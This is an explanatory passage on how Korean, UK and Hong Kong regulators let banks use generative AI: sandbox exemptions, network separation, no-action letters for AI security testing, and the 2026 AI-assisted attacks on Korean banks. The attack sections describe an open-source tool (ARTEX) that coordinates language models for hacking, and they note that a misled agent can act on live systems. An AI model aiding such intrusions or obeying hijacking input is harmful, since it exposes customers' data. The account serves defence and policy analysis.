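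A chatbot makes this harder because customers type whatever they like. Someone asking about a loan may give her name and employer and mention that she lost her job last week. The bank would need a filter to remove such details before the message leaves its network, and the filter would sometimes miss one. The bank would learn more by testing the filter with thousands of realistic messages than from a written assurance that it works.

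If the model runs abroad, the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, takes part in granting the exemption and can add conditions on how the bank processes, transfers and protects the data. The FSC can also require particular terms in the bank's contract with an overseas AI developer, according to Choi and colleagues. These terms give the supervisors some influence over a company they don't oversee. For example, a contract could forbid the developer from training its models on the bank's data, or require it to give notice before withdrawing a model. One bank has little bargaining power over a large American developer, but the developer would find it harder to refuse a condition that the FSC sets for every Korean applicant.

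### A chatbot that qualifies and one that does not

Suppose the bank designs its chatbot to explain loans and fees. When a customer asks about early repayment, the bank's own software finds the terms of her contract, replaces her name and account number with a code, and sends the terms and her question to the model. The reply comes back through the same connection. The bank has a plan for correcting wrong answers and compensating customers, and its contract with the developer contains the terms the FSC wants. This chatbot should qualify because it needs an exemption from the server provision, uses only pseudonymised data, and is similar to services the FSC has already approved. Approval is likely but not certain, because the committee has wide discretion.

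Now suppose the bank wants the chatbot to give an instant view on whether the customer will get a new loan, and proposes to send her name, national identification number and full credit history to a model overseas. This would not qualify under the first stage of the roadmap, which covers only pseudonymised data. Better encryption wouldn't help, because the developer would still receive information that identifies her. The bank could redesign the service so that its own credit-scoring system assesses her and the model only explains the result, or it could wait for the second stage.

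An exemption from network separation may also not cover everything the bank plans to do. In October 2026 the FSC designated a Mirae Asset Securities service that explains a product by recorded video instead of in person or by video call. Customers can put further questions to an AI chatbot or a human adviser. If the bank wanted its chatbot to take over a required explanation of a loan, it would have to check whether it also needed an exemption from the sales rules. AI agents that move money raise separate questions. *'AI가 대신 이체' 내년 1월 실증…금융위, '지급지시업' 신설 추진* (김, 2026) reports that trials of these agents are due to begin in January 2027.

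### What the FSC has approved

The first window, from 16 to 27 September 2024, drew 141 applications from 74 firms. The FSC approved ten services from nine of the firms on 27 November and announced the decision on 9 December. Asia Economy's *Financial Services Commission Designates First Innovative Service Based on Generative AI* describes services that answer financial questions in everyday language, talk customers through currency exchange and asset management, and analyse what a person's insurance covers. Several resemble the loan chatbot. The nine firms were banks, securities firms, life insurers and a card company, and three of them belonged to KB Financial Group.

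Many later designations were for tools that customers never see. On 25 June 2025 the FSC approved a service for the Korea Securities Depository, which holds the country's securities in custody. Asia Economy's *KSD's Generative AI Internal Network Designated as Innovative Financial Service* reports that the depository planned an AI portal for its employees and would pilot a legal assistant and a coding assistant. At the same meeting the FSC approved 13 services that use generative AI in internal systems, from SK Telecom and nine other companies. A coding assistant can still leak confidential material or introduce a security flaw, but it cannot give borrowers wrong information about fees.

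By 15 April 2026, the FSC had designated 169 generative AI services, and firms had launched 45 of them. On 7 October it added 21 more, from KakaoPay and 13 other companies, bringing the total to at least 190. By then the whole sandbox had reached 1,164 designations, up from 705 in June 2025, including services that don't use AI.

The 45 launches are a better measure of progress than the designations. Some of the other 124 services had probably received approval only recently, and some firms may have applied before they had a working product. Other firms were waiting for security checks or had to seek approval again because the model had changed.

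### Changing the model after approval

Until April 2026, even a minor change of model could require a firm to get a new designation. AI developers often update their models several times a year, so a bank could win approval for a chatbot and then see a better model released before launch. The bank then had to either launch with the outdated model or delay further.

Since 15 April 2026, a bank that wants to switch models has started by checking for itself how the new model affects security. It sends a written confirmation to the Fintech Support Center, which the FSI reviews to decide whether the impact is minor, moderate or significant. If the impact is minor, the bank can switch immediately. If it is moderate, the bank must submit its own security measures and wait for the FSI to evaluate them. A significant change goes through the old procedure, The Asia Business Daily reports. A new version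 from the same developer, over the same connection, would probably count as minor, but a move to a different developer with servers in another country probably wouldn't.

The new procedure removes a delay that did little for customers, but its three levels measure the effect on security, not the quality of the answers. An updated model could be just as secure as the old one and misquote repayment fees twice as often. The bank should test the new model on its standard loan questions before switching, and keep the results in case an examiner asks.

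### The separate exemption for office software

Banks also want to use ordinary office programs that run over the internet, such as video conferencing and shared documents, known as software as a service (SaaS). Like generative AI, SaaS conflicted with network separation because it passes data between the bank and an outside company's computers. At first the FSC allowed it only through the sandbox. Asia Economy's *Cloud-Based Office Management Software* explains that the authorities planned a general exception once they had enough cases to settle their security concerns.

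That exception took effect on 20 April 2026. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) confirms that firms can now use such software for administrative and back-office work without a sandbox application. They may use only products that the FSI has assessed, and they must block other internet access from the computers they use for it, encrypt the connection and monitor activity. The main procedural change, according to Kim & Chang, is that a firm now checks its own security measures twice a year and reports to its own information protection committee, instead of submitting the measures for official review.

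The loan chatbot can't use this exception because it covers staff computers but not servers, and it excludes personal credit information even when pseudonymised. A bank that wants to process pseudonymised records in an online program still has to go through the sandbox.

It is less clear whether office programs with a built-in AI assistant need a sandbox exemption. In 2024 the authorities told firms that generative AI delivered as SaaS still needed sandbox approval if it required an exception to network separation. The 2026 rule provides such an exception for SaaS, but firms must control add-ons and functions that they have not approved. A bank should get a written answer before letting staff turn on the assistant.

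### Is case-by-case permission too slow, and does it favour large firms?

Ahn and colleagues saw the risk of delay soon after the sandbox opened. The law gives other authorities 30 days to reply to an application but does not specify what happens if they miss the deadline. In May 2026 the FSC acknowledged that the slow easing of network separation might hold back the industry's use of AI. Changes to the underlying rules have been even slower. Lee of DigitalToday reported that the authorities typically reviewed whether to change a rule three years and nine months after a service began, three months before a four-year exemption would run out. The FSC now plans to conduct this review after as little as one year.

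Financial technology startups made up 56% of the firms entering the sandbox in 2019 but 7% in 2025. The FSC says that startups' participation has declined, so the drop may not be due only to any increase in bank applications after the 2024 roadmap. Large groups can spread the cost of applying across many services. Edaily's *KB금융, 올해 AI 관련 혁신금융 21건 지정…이재근호 AX 가속* (2026) counts 21 AI-related designations for KB Financial Group alone in 2026 by late September, as many as KakaoPay and 13 other companies received together in October.

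The authorities reply that firms differ in their ability to withstand an attack, so the strongest should go first. The temporary exemptions for AI security tools in 2026 followed the same reasoning. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, supports a cautious approach. He told Park that every new outside connection gives hackers another way in, and proposed varying the degree of separation with the importance of the systems and data.

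The FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, has also defended the sandbox's economic record, citing 6.23 trillion won in investment and 4,794 jobs by the end of March 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Lee Eog-weon*). These figures cover every kind of service in the sandbox, and some of the investment might have happened anyway, so they are weak evidence on whether individual permission is a good way to regulate generative AI.

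The security argument is strong for a chatbot that handles customers' credit data, but weak for another internal writing assistant like those the FSC has already approved. The authorities wrote a general rule for office software after collecting cases. They could do the same for low-risk uses of generative AI, although they had less experience than the 169 designations would suggest, because only 45 services had launched by April 2026.

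In June 2026 the FSC announced changes to help smaller firms. It will raise the cap on support for testing costs from 120 million to 200 million won, pay all of a small firm's liability insurance premium instead of up to half, and simplify the review of services that resemble ones already approved. It will also grant promising startups exclusive rights from the day they enter the sandbox. A small lender whose competitors already have loan chatbots would gain little from exclusive rights and should benefit more from the simpler review. But the FSC intends to lift network separation completely for the most capable firms first, so the lender could still be applying for permission for each chatbot after the largest banks have stopped needing it.

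## Deciding when a bank may connect its internal network to outside AI models

The sandbox exemptions mostly covered services for customers and tools for staff. In 2026 Korean banks also wanted to connect to outside AI models to find weaknesses in their own systems before hackers did.

Suppose the bank has built its loan chatbot, and its security staff want an outside model to check the code for mistakes that would expose borrowers' records. The model might find mistakes in an afternoon that the staff had missed for years. But the bank has to connect to the developer's computers to send the code. Anyone who steals the login for that connection, or breaks into the AI service, could obtain the code or find a route into the bank. The danger is greater if the bank uses an AI agent that can run tests on live systems, because a hacker who misleads the agent can make it act on those systems.

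Keeping the connection closed doesn't stop hackers from using AI, since the rule binds only the bank. Investigators linked an AI tool called ARTEX to a series of attacks on Korean financial firms in autumn 2026. According to *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), a Chinese security engineer built it to help organisations check their own networks. After the attacks, the developer's side added a ban on malicious use to the instructions, but the code is public and anyone can alter it.

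The bank also has options between a full connection and none. It can copy the chatbot's code to a computer that can't reach its ledger and let the model examine the code there. This gives the bank much of the benefit with less exposure, although the code still leaves the bank. It wouldn't work for continuously monitoring live systems, which requires a lasting connection.

### Mythos and the first responses

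On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most powerful model. The company reported that in testing the model had found thousands of serious weaknesses across all major operating systems and web browsers. Because hackers could misuse this ability, Anthropic released the model only through Project Glasswing, a joint security project with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies.

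Banks depend on the same operating systems and browsers, and on a lot of their own code. Few people had the skill to search all of this software for weaknesses, which gave banks some protection, but supervisors could no longer count on that after Mythos.

Authorities reacted to the AI model Mythos within a week, according to Financial News' *Ultra-Powerful AI ‘Mythos’ Triggers Global Cybersecurity and Financial Alarm* (2026). In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve held an emergency call with the heads of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to find out how well the banks could withstand AI-based attacks. Officials reportedly urged the banks to use Mythos to strengthen their security. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre began an emergency risk assessment of major financial institutions.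 In Korea, the FSS called in security staff from banks and other firms on 13 April, and the FSC set up a task force that month with the FSS, the FSI and firms' security chiefs.

A Korean bank could not have followed the advice given to American banks, because connecting its internal systems to Mythos would have broken the network separation rule. Some Korean experts told Financial News that the authorities' work on AI in finance had dealt mainly with data, consumer protection and transparency, and that nobody had prepared for a cyberattack that spreads through the whole financial system. One anonymous security expert wanted stress tests based on AI attacks and a joint response by financial regulators, the central bank and the intelligence agencies. The FSC first took a quicker step by letting some firms use AI for defence.

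### The one-year letters of May 2026

Under the measure the FSC presented on 22 May, a firm could apply for relief from network separation if it had at least 10 trillion won in assets (about $7 billion), had at least 1,000 permanent staff, and was legally required to appoint a chief information security officer. Forty-nine firms qualified. Outside experts then assess each applicant's security management and AI capability. A firm that passes receives a one-year no-action letter on network separation.

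The letter allows the firm to have advanced AI models look for weaknesses in its systems and to use security software that runs over the internet. The bank in the example could let a model inspect its loan chatbot under such a letter, but it would still need a sandbox exemption to run the chatbot for customers.

In return, the firm must apply substitute controls and use only certified services. *보안목적 AI '망분리 의무' 적용 안한다…금융사 10곳에 비조치의견서 발급* (김, 2026) adds that the firm must monitor and control whether personal credit information, identification numbers or other important data leave its network. This monitoring is more useful than the certificates, because an auditor who certifies a supplier has checked the supplier's general security, not how a particular bank has set up its end of the connection.

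Firms must also report to the government what they learn from the tests, including how attackers could use advanced models and which defences work. The FSC plans to turn these reports into guidelines for the whole sector, which is sensible because a weakness in one bank's software may well exist at others that use the same product. However, a bank may hesitate to describe its weaknesses in detail to authorities that can punish it for them. The FSC offered some leniency for a different problem, which is that security updates sometimes break working systems, so banks may delay installing them for fear of a penalty. It said it would reduce or waive sanctions for minor faults caused by these updates, provided the firm restores service promptly and protects its customers.

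The FSC planned three rounds: about 10 firms by June or July, 10 to 20 more in August and September, and the rest in the last quarter of the year. Among firms that didn't apply, the FSI offered to check up to 17 for AI-related weaknesses by July.

The first ten firms received their letters in June. They were four banks (Shinhan, Hana, Woori and KakaoBank), the securities firms KB, NH and Mirae Asset, the insurers Samsung Fire and Hanwha Life, and Hyundai Card.

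### Who applied and who could not

The lawmaker Park Min-kyu told a parliamentary audit on 8 October that only 20 of the 49 eligible firms had applied for the relief. 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진* reports that he attributed this to the relief's one-year limit, the lack of any provision for extending it, and the expense of setting up the security systems. A bank that invested in June 2026 might have to switch everything off in June 2027.

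These reasons are plausible, but Park was arguing for a looser rule, and the number of applicants is weaker evidence than it seems. The first round had only about ten places, so 20 applicants would have been about twice as many as the FSC could take. In September an FSS official also described demand as high. Firms may have held back because of the cost, because they expected to lose to bigger competitors, or because they knew later rounds were coming.

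On 3 September the FSC widened the second round to 75 eligible firms, Financial News reported. A financial company now needed 2 trillion won in assets and 300 permanent staff. Sixteen electronic finance businesses, such as payment companies, could also apply. These had to handle at least 2 trillion won in transactions a year and earn more than 10% of their revenue from such services. In both groups, the chief security officer could not hold another IT post. The FSC planned to choose up to 15 firms.

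Small firms still had a poor chance. The experts score applicants on their security and use of AI, and an FSS official acknowledged that large firms had an advantage because they had used AI more. 임 (2026), in *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'*, also quotes someone in the industry who wanted the FSC to accept as many firms as possible that met the standard, rather than limit the number. That would be fairer and probably safer, since a firm that meets the standard doesn't become less secure because 15 others scored higher. The limit makes sense only if the authorities lack the staff to supervise more firms, which may be the case.

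Smaller lenders have a more basic problem, a shortage of security staff. Park told the audit that savings banks have about six on average, and he proposed that the FSC lead development of a shared AI security system for them. FSC Chairman Lee Eog-weon said he would look into it.

The FSC also gave interim results from the first round in September. The models read codebases of several million to tens of millions of lines within hours, and they worked equally well for experienced and inexperienced staff. The reviewers thought the weaknesses the models found were unlikely to lead directly to a security incident, because firms had other layers of protection. But they advised firms to keep better track of the systems they expose to the internet and to install security updates promptly. Less than a month later, hackers attacked internet-exposed systems.

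### The attacks of autumn 2026

A data breach at Shinhan Bank came to light on 30 September. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reports that by 5 October, attackers had hit seven firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people. On 14 October the FSC put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 records. The affected firms include four banks, four savings banks, two credit finance companies, two cryptocurrency businesses and two online investment firms, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

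Between 30 September and early November, 37 firms reported 40 security incidents. Park reports that these exposed more than 473,000 records and that thieves took at least 1 billion won. The November figures cover every security incident that firms reported, while the October figures covered only attacks in which the authorities suspected AI agents. The increase from 16 firms to 37 therefore does not show that AI-assisted attacks more than doubled.

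Losses varied widely between firms. Shinhan reported about 25,000 affected customers and Hana 89. Yegaram, a savings bank, lost about 40,000 records. KB Kookmin Bank first reported 119 affected customers, but by November the figure for an attack on a mobile system its employees use had reached 2,091, according to 서 (2026), in *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정*. Early counts like these tend to rise because firms find more traces of intruders as they search.

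The attackers mostly avoided the banks' core systems, which hold accounts and move money. They got in through systems for loan enquiries, loan brokers and staff support. At Shinhan they obtained names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, and at some other firms resident registration numbers, which Koreans use as proof of identity. By mid-October regulators had found no evidence that account numbers, card numbers or passwords had leaked. The data that did leak is still very useful to criminals. For example, someone who knows a customer's income and loan limit can phone her with a convincing offer of a cheaper loan.

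By 8 October, regulators had reviewed 555 firms in 12 areas and found deficiencies, many of them basic, at 130 (23%). Firms failed to install security updates, lost track of systems that the manufacturer no longer supported, left their networks unmonitored for part of the day, or had weak checks on who could use systems open to outsiders. These problems were relatively common among electronic finance businesses and online investment firms.

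### What investigators established about AI's role

The best evidence is a report that the American security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Its investigators traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of his sessions with AI systems, which showed that he had used ARTEX with several large language models, mainly one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. ARTEX coordinates models that the user chooses and is not itself a model. The models CrowdStrike identified, which Lee (2026) names in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, do not include Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld for fear of attacks.

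Moon (2026) reports in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, answered "All of it" when asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do. But Meyers also blamed the victims' poor basic security. Firms that had tested only their central banking system had left staff systems and other connections exposed. CrowdStrike sells security products and gains when banks worry about AI. Meyers's advice to fix ordinary faults first is more credible because it does less to sell AI defences.

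최 (2026), in *"AI가 은행을 뚫었다?"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹이 남긴 경고*, gives AI a smaller role, as an accelerator that shortened the searching and repetitive work people used to do. Supervisors should expect more attacks from the hackers they already know about if AI only saves time, but attacks from many more people if it also supplies the skill. CrowdStrike's session records support the view that AI supplied skill to this attacker, but one case can't show how common such attackers are.

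Much remained uncertain when these reports appeared:

- The attacker's identity. CrowdStrike judged that he was probably a Chinese speaker seeking money. In one session he had asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher, after first entering a birth date that would make him 19, and the details may be false.
- Whether one attacker was responsible. Police were considering both an individual and an organised group, and the FSC was still investigating whether the same hackers had attacked all 16 firms.
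- How many attacks involved AI agents. President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that "signs have emerged" of agents in at least some of them, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. On 19 October, when the heads of the five largest commercial banks testified in parliament, Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*, still described the use of agents as a suspicion.

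### The decision to phase out network separation

At first, the attacks slowed the easing of the rule. On 4 October the FSC's chairman called for banks to fight AI with AI, and two days later news came that the FSC had postponed naming the second-round firms, planned for 7 October. 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절 [AI 해킹 후폭풍]*, call this a zigzag course. They suggest that the FSC wanted a closer look at applicants' security because first-round firms were among the victims. A later account attributes the delay to the work of responding to the attacks, and both explanations may be true.

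The FSC disclosed its decision on 5 November at a meeting with the heads of the industry associations. Lee Eog-weon announced a task force that would draft a plan by the first quarter of 2027 to replace network separation with an AI-based security framework. He also ordered chief executives to set up emergency response teams immediately, and the authorities began checking the security of about 580 firms, according to 류 (2026), in *이억원 금융위원장 “금융사 CEO, 비상대응반 즉시 꾸려라”…580곳 보안 전수점검 극약처방*.

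The authorities had concluded that one-year exemptions for security work were too short and too narrow to help much. The task force will decide which firms can stop complying with the rule first, what procedure they must follow and which controls will replace the rule. The deadline of the first quarter of 2027 applies only to the plan, and the rule stays in force meanwhile.

The FSC also completed the second round in early November, a month late. It chose 13 firms, including NH NongHyup Bank, the Industrial Bank of Korea, the insurers Samsung Life and Kyobo Life, and the payment companies KakaoPay and Toss Pay. That brought the total to 23. KB Kookmin Bank was again not chosen and is now the only one of the five largest banks without a letter. Its data leak may have counted against it, but the FSC gave no public reason. Shinhan and Hana also had leaks, but only after they had received their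 letters.

### Do the attacks support either side?

Network separation didn't stop the attacks, but the rule covers internal systems and can't protect a website that loan brokers have to reach from their own offices. A senior official told 박 and 조 that the rule had little direct connection with the leaks, though he wanted to loosen it anyway to prepare for more advanced attacks. Opponents of separation can cite the breaches as evidence that it is not enough by itself, but not that it is useless.

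Supporters of the separation rule draw the opposite lesson from the same events. They argue that separation may be why the attackers reached borrowers' details but not, as far as regulators knew in mid-October, account numbers or passwords. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown that the attackers tried to reach the core systems and failed, and no large Korean bank operated without the rule for comparison.

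The attacks are equally poor evidence about the effect of the no-action letters, because five banks are too few to compare. Of the three largest banks that had letters, Shinhan and Hana lost data and Woori reported no leak. Of the two without letters, KB Kookmin lost data and NongHyup reported no leak. There is also no sign that hackers used the new connections to get in.

The better argument for connecting banks to outside models is that the models are good at finding security weaknesses. A model that reads tens of millions of lines of code in hours could check a neglected loan-broker website as easily as the ledger and repeat the check after every change, which a bank with 40 security staff cannot do. However, finding many of the faults at the 130 deficient firms did not require an advanced model, and a longer list of weaknesses will not much help a firm that hasn't installed the updates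 it already has.

The warning against loosening the rule too early therefore applies most strongly to firms like these. Some of the larger electronic finance businesses became eligible for letters just weeks before regulators found that deficiencies were common in that part of the sector. The warning applies less to the biggest banks, but Shinhan passed the expert screening in June and still lost 25,000 customers' details in the autumn. Passing the screening, whatever it covered, did not guarantee that the bank had secured its outward-facing systems. 이 (2026), in *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나*, reports calls to verify that replacement controls work in practice before the FSC goes further. Hwang Suk-jin, the professor who favours different degrees of separation, similarly wants the authorities to focus more on evaluating controls and outside connections than on meeting a deadline.

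Some of the disagreement comes from treating different uses alike. A connection that lets a model inspect code can be narrow, and the bank can close it when the inspection ends. There is a good case for allowing more of these connections, and for longer, because attackers already have similar tools. Lifting the rule altogether would allow lasting connections for every kind of service, including customer chatbots and agents that make payments. Hurrying that decision is riskier, and the FSC should have the results of the first two rounds before it decides.

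### Checks before approving a connection

The loan chatbot would itself be a tempting target because it faces the public, deals with loans and can look up borrowers' records, much like the systems the attackers entered in October. A supervisor should therefore examine the systems around the new connection as well as the connection.

The supervisor should first ask for a complete list of what the bank runs, including cloud services, freely available software components and old websites that only brokers use. The FSS told firms in September to manage all of these together and to rank security updates by each system's importance and exposure to attack, as 임 reported. The supervisor could compare the list with an independent scan of what is visible from the internet. If the scan finds a site missing from the list, the bank isn't ready to connect its internal network to outside AI models.

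Testers should next check access rights. The chatbot has to confirm that a customer has logged in and that the customer is allowed to see each record. Testers should try to obtain other people's records using the logins of ordinary customers, staff and loan brokers.

The bank should then show that the connection goes only to the approved AI service, that each internal system using it can send only the data it needs to, and that staff will notice and can block unusual flows of customer data going out or unusual requests coming in. An attacker can change internet addresses faster than a bank can block them, so staff have to watch for suspicious behaviour, including at night, such as one user requesting many customers' records within minutes.

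The supervisor should also assume that an intruder will eventually get in. At an FSI conference on 12 November, the FSI's Heo Se-kyung urged firms to stop trusting users merely because they are inside the network and to keep checking their access rights, an approach known as zero trust. *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제* (이, 2026) reports that Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio said firms must stop an attacker in one system from reaching the core ones. Illumio profits from that advice because it sells software for containing intruders, but the advice is sound. The bank can test its containment by having testers take control of a copy of the chatbot's server and try to reach a copy of the ledger. If they succeed, the bank has not replaced the protection that network separation provided.

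Approval should depend on the results of such tests, not on the bank's written description of its controls. The bank should repeat the tests when the model, the supplier or the systems behind the connection change. It also needs to know how to close the connection within minutes and keep serving customers without the chatbot. It should have a plan to tell affected customers what leaked and compensate them, which the FSS already expects of firms after a breach.

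## Running AI test programmes in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, and judging their results

Korean banks enter the FSC's sandbox to get permission to use outside AI models that a rule would otherwise block. Banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong can usually connect to an outside model without that kind of permission, so test programmes there instead help firms find out whether an AI system works and let regulators see it before most customers do.

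The FCA runs the Supercharged Sandbox for early experiments and AI Live Testing for systems close to launch or already in use. The HKMA runs the GenA.I. Sandbox, which three other Hong Kong regulators joined in 2026.

### The design choices

| | Supercharged Sandbox | AI Live Testing | GenA.I. Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Artificial and prepared datasets | Data from real use | Banks' own data, masked where possible, plus public and artificial data |
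| Customers | None | Real customers | Mostly staff testers, with some customer volunteers |
| Computing power | Supplied | Not part of the offer | Supplied free |
| Rules | In force | In force, though the FCA may waive or modify one for a participant | In force |
| Main publication | Showcase of prototypes | Evaluation due in early 2027 | Report on the first group |

Artificial data, or synthetic data, imitates the patterns in real records without describing real people. The bank with the loan chatbot could test it on 10,000 invented borrowers without putting anyone's privacy at risk. But the test questions tend to be ones that the people who created the data thought of. They may leave out, for example, a customer with two loans who asks about "the fee" without saying which loan she means.

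Only a trial with real customers shows what people do with the AI's answers, including whether they notice a wrong one. The trial can also cost customers money, so the bank needs a plan for putting mistakes right before the trial starts.

Free computing power matters most to small firms, and to any bank that wants to adapt a model instead of renting one. Waiving a rule lets a firm test something it could not otherwise offer. If the rules stay in force, customers keep their protection, but a cautious bank won't test anything it thinks might be illegal. Unless the regulator publishes the results, banks outside the programme may repeat mistakes that participants have already made.

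### The Supercharged Sandbox

The first group had 23 firms. The FCA put 11 under retail innovation, including the savings app Chip and the Principality building society, and 12 under wholesale markets and compliance, including Virgin Money and Shawbrook. The firms had access to high-performance computing, prepared datasets and AI tools, and presented the results to industry leaders, technology partners and regulators on 28 and 29 January 2026.

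The 21 organisations in the second group can use Nvidia's computing and software as well as Anthropic's models. About one applicant in six got into the first group and about one in ten into the second. The FCA has also started an Agentic Academy, a ten-week course on AI agents for selected firms.

The bank could use this programme to build a first version of its loan chatbot and find out whether the idea is worth pursuing, but it would learn little about how often the chatbot misleads real borrowers. Other banks wouldn't learn much about that from a showcase either, because each firm chooses what to demonstrate.

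### AI Live Testing

The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 and summarised the 67 responses in its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025). Many firms said their trial systems worked technically but never reached customers because of unclear rules and a shortage of skills, a problem the FCA calls "proof of concept paralysis". Respondents broadly welcomed the plan, though only 15 were regulated firms. The other 52 included consultancies, technology providers and AI specialists, some of which could expect to sell services to firms that test more.

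To join, a firm needs a well-developed system that it plans to launch within months, some completed tests, and a way to measure the system's specific risks in live use. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the system must also matter to financial services, so the loan chatbot would probably qualify, but tools for marketing or human resources may not.

The bank would then go through three phases. In the discovery phase, it would explain to the FCA what the chatbot is for, how it is built, who oversees it and what could go wrong, such as a wrong answer about early repayment fees. In the second phase, framework validation, the FCA and its technical partner would assess whether the bank's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. If the bank proposed to track only response times and customer satisfaction, they should object that neither would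 reveal a misquoted fee.

In the third phase, the bank runs the chatbot with real customers and monitors it against the measures agreed earlier. The bank does the testing itself, then evaluates the findings with the FCA. A group's live testing takes roughly six months, depending on how quickly useful data builds up.

The technical partner is Advai, a London company specialising in automated testing of AI. Its staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements, and the FCA passes them everything that firms submit, including their applications. Advai gives the FCA skills that few regulators have in-house. It also responded to the FCA's proposal, and because it sells AI testing, it gains if the programme leads to the conclusion that firms need more of it. The FCA can manage this modest conflict of interest by writing the conclusions itself.

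The FCA tests the whole system, not just the underlying model. According to Towers (2026) in *AI Live Testing*, it also examines human oversight and the controls on the model's inputs and outputs, because it thinks the risks of AI can be understood only in a specific use. This approach suits the loan chatbot because the same model could be harmless when it summarises a leaflet but harmful when it quotes a fee. It also suits the bank's position, since the bank can't change the model itself but can change nearly everything around it.

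Under the FCA's terms, participation does not include auditing, technical certification or checks on compliance with other frameworks. The FCA may give a participant individual guidance, or waive or modify a requirement where it sees fit. It can also end a firm's participation at any time.

The first group started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl, the lender Gain Credit and the insurer Homeprotect. Eight firms joined in April 2026: Barclays, UBS, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), Aereve, Coadjute and Palindrome. The FCA reports that their projects include support for people choosing investments, explanations of credit scores, payments made by AI agents, and checks for money laundering. Some use neurosymbolic AI, which combines a learned model with explicit logical rules. In a loan chatbot, for example, the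 model could interpret the customer's question while a fixed formula calculates the fee.

Scottish Widows has taken part in both groups of AI Live Testing and in the second group of the Supercharged Sandbox. It may have a different project in each. But places are scarce, and the FCA's selection panel is supposed to make each group broadly representative of the market, including smaller firms.

### What the FCA has published

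The FCA first planned to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing towards the end of 2026, but has since moved the date to the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes. Until then, the closest thing to findings from the first group is the FCA's promised report on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026). The report came out in October and takes examples from both test programmes, ordinary supervision and talks with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the report's purpose as helping firms apply the existing rules to AI. The examples are useful to a bank designing a chatbot, but they can't show whether firms that went through a test programme made fewer mistakes than firms that didn't.

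On 18 November the FCA (2026) added a platform that gathers real examples of AI in use across financial services. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) gives figures for its older Regulatory Sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways. AI featured in 37% of applications, up from 31% in 2025, and 92% of the firms were using the services for the first time. These figures measure demand for the FCA's help but not its effect.

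The evaluation will have to address how accurate an AI system needs to be. Respondents asked in 2025 whether 95% accuracy would be enough where 90% would not, and whether a system should match human staff or outperform them. If the loan chatbot answered 10,000 questions a day with 95% accuracy, it would give 500 wrong answers. Call-centre staff also make mistakes, and a bank that has never measured their error rate cannot tell whether the chatbot does better or worse.

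Some respondents wanted the FCA to publish typical performance ranges for similar systems. The programme is probably too small for that. About 15 firms have taken part, and their projects range from credit scoring to anti-money laundering, so the FCA may have only one or two systems of each kind.

### Hong Kong's GenA.I. Sandbox

The HKMA started its sandbox in 2024 with Cyberport, whose supercomputing centre runs the trials. It chose 15 uses of AI from more than 40 submissions for the first group. Ten banks had proposed them with four technology partners. For the second group, announced in October 2025, it chose 27 from more than 60 submissions, and the number of banks doubled to 20 (HKMA, 2025). Six of the original ten banks returned, including HSBC and Standard Chartered (HKMA, *Second cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases*, 2025).

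The HKMA judges proposals on how innovative and complex they are, how much they could contribute to the industry and whether they would use the shared computing power fairly. Three academics advised it on the second cohort. The HKMA's *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* requires every project to include some work on AI safety, such as detecting bias or monitoring output. It also says that the HKMA prefers projects that test a wide range of safeguards to simpler or more common projects.

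Those criteria make sense if the aim is to discover new techniques, but they make the sandbox less representative of what banks use. A chatbot that answers questions about loan fees is neither novel nor complex, so it might lose its place to a more ambitious system. But many banks will offer this sort of chatbot to customers, so supervisors need to know its error rate.

A bank admitted to the programme gets free use of Cyberport's graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. The HKMA encourages banks to mask customers' details in the training data and provides a secure way to transfer it. Supervisors comment on the project while the bank is still building it, when changes are easier to make. They could tell the bank, for example, that its chatbot should hand over to a person whenever a customer mentions missed payments. These comments aren't approval, and the HKMA states that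 admission is not an endorsement. A bank that wants to launch its system afterwards must follow its usual procedures for new technology.

The supply of computing power also affects what banks can learn from the sandbox. Many banks in the first group fine-tuned models that anyone can download, which means they trained them further on banking material. In one project, a smaller model trained on past fraud investigations was comparable in accuracy to a much larger general model, according to Chu (2025), in *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium*. A bank that rents a commercial model over the internet can't simply copy that approach, because it has less freedom to adapt the model.

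### Using AI to check AI

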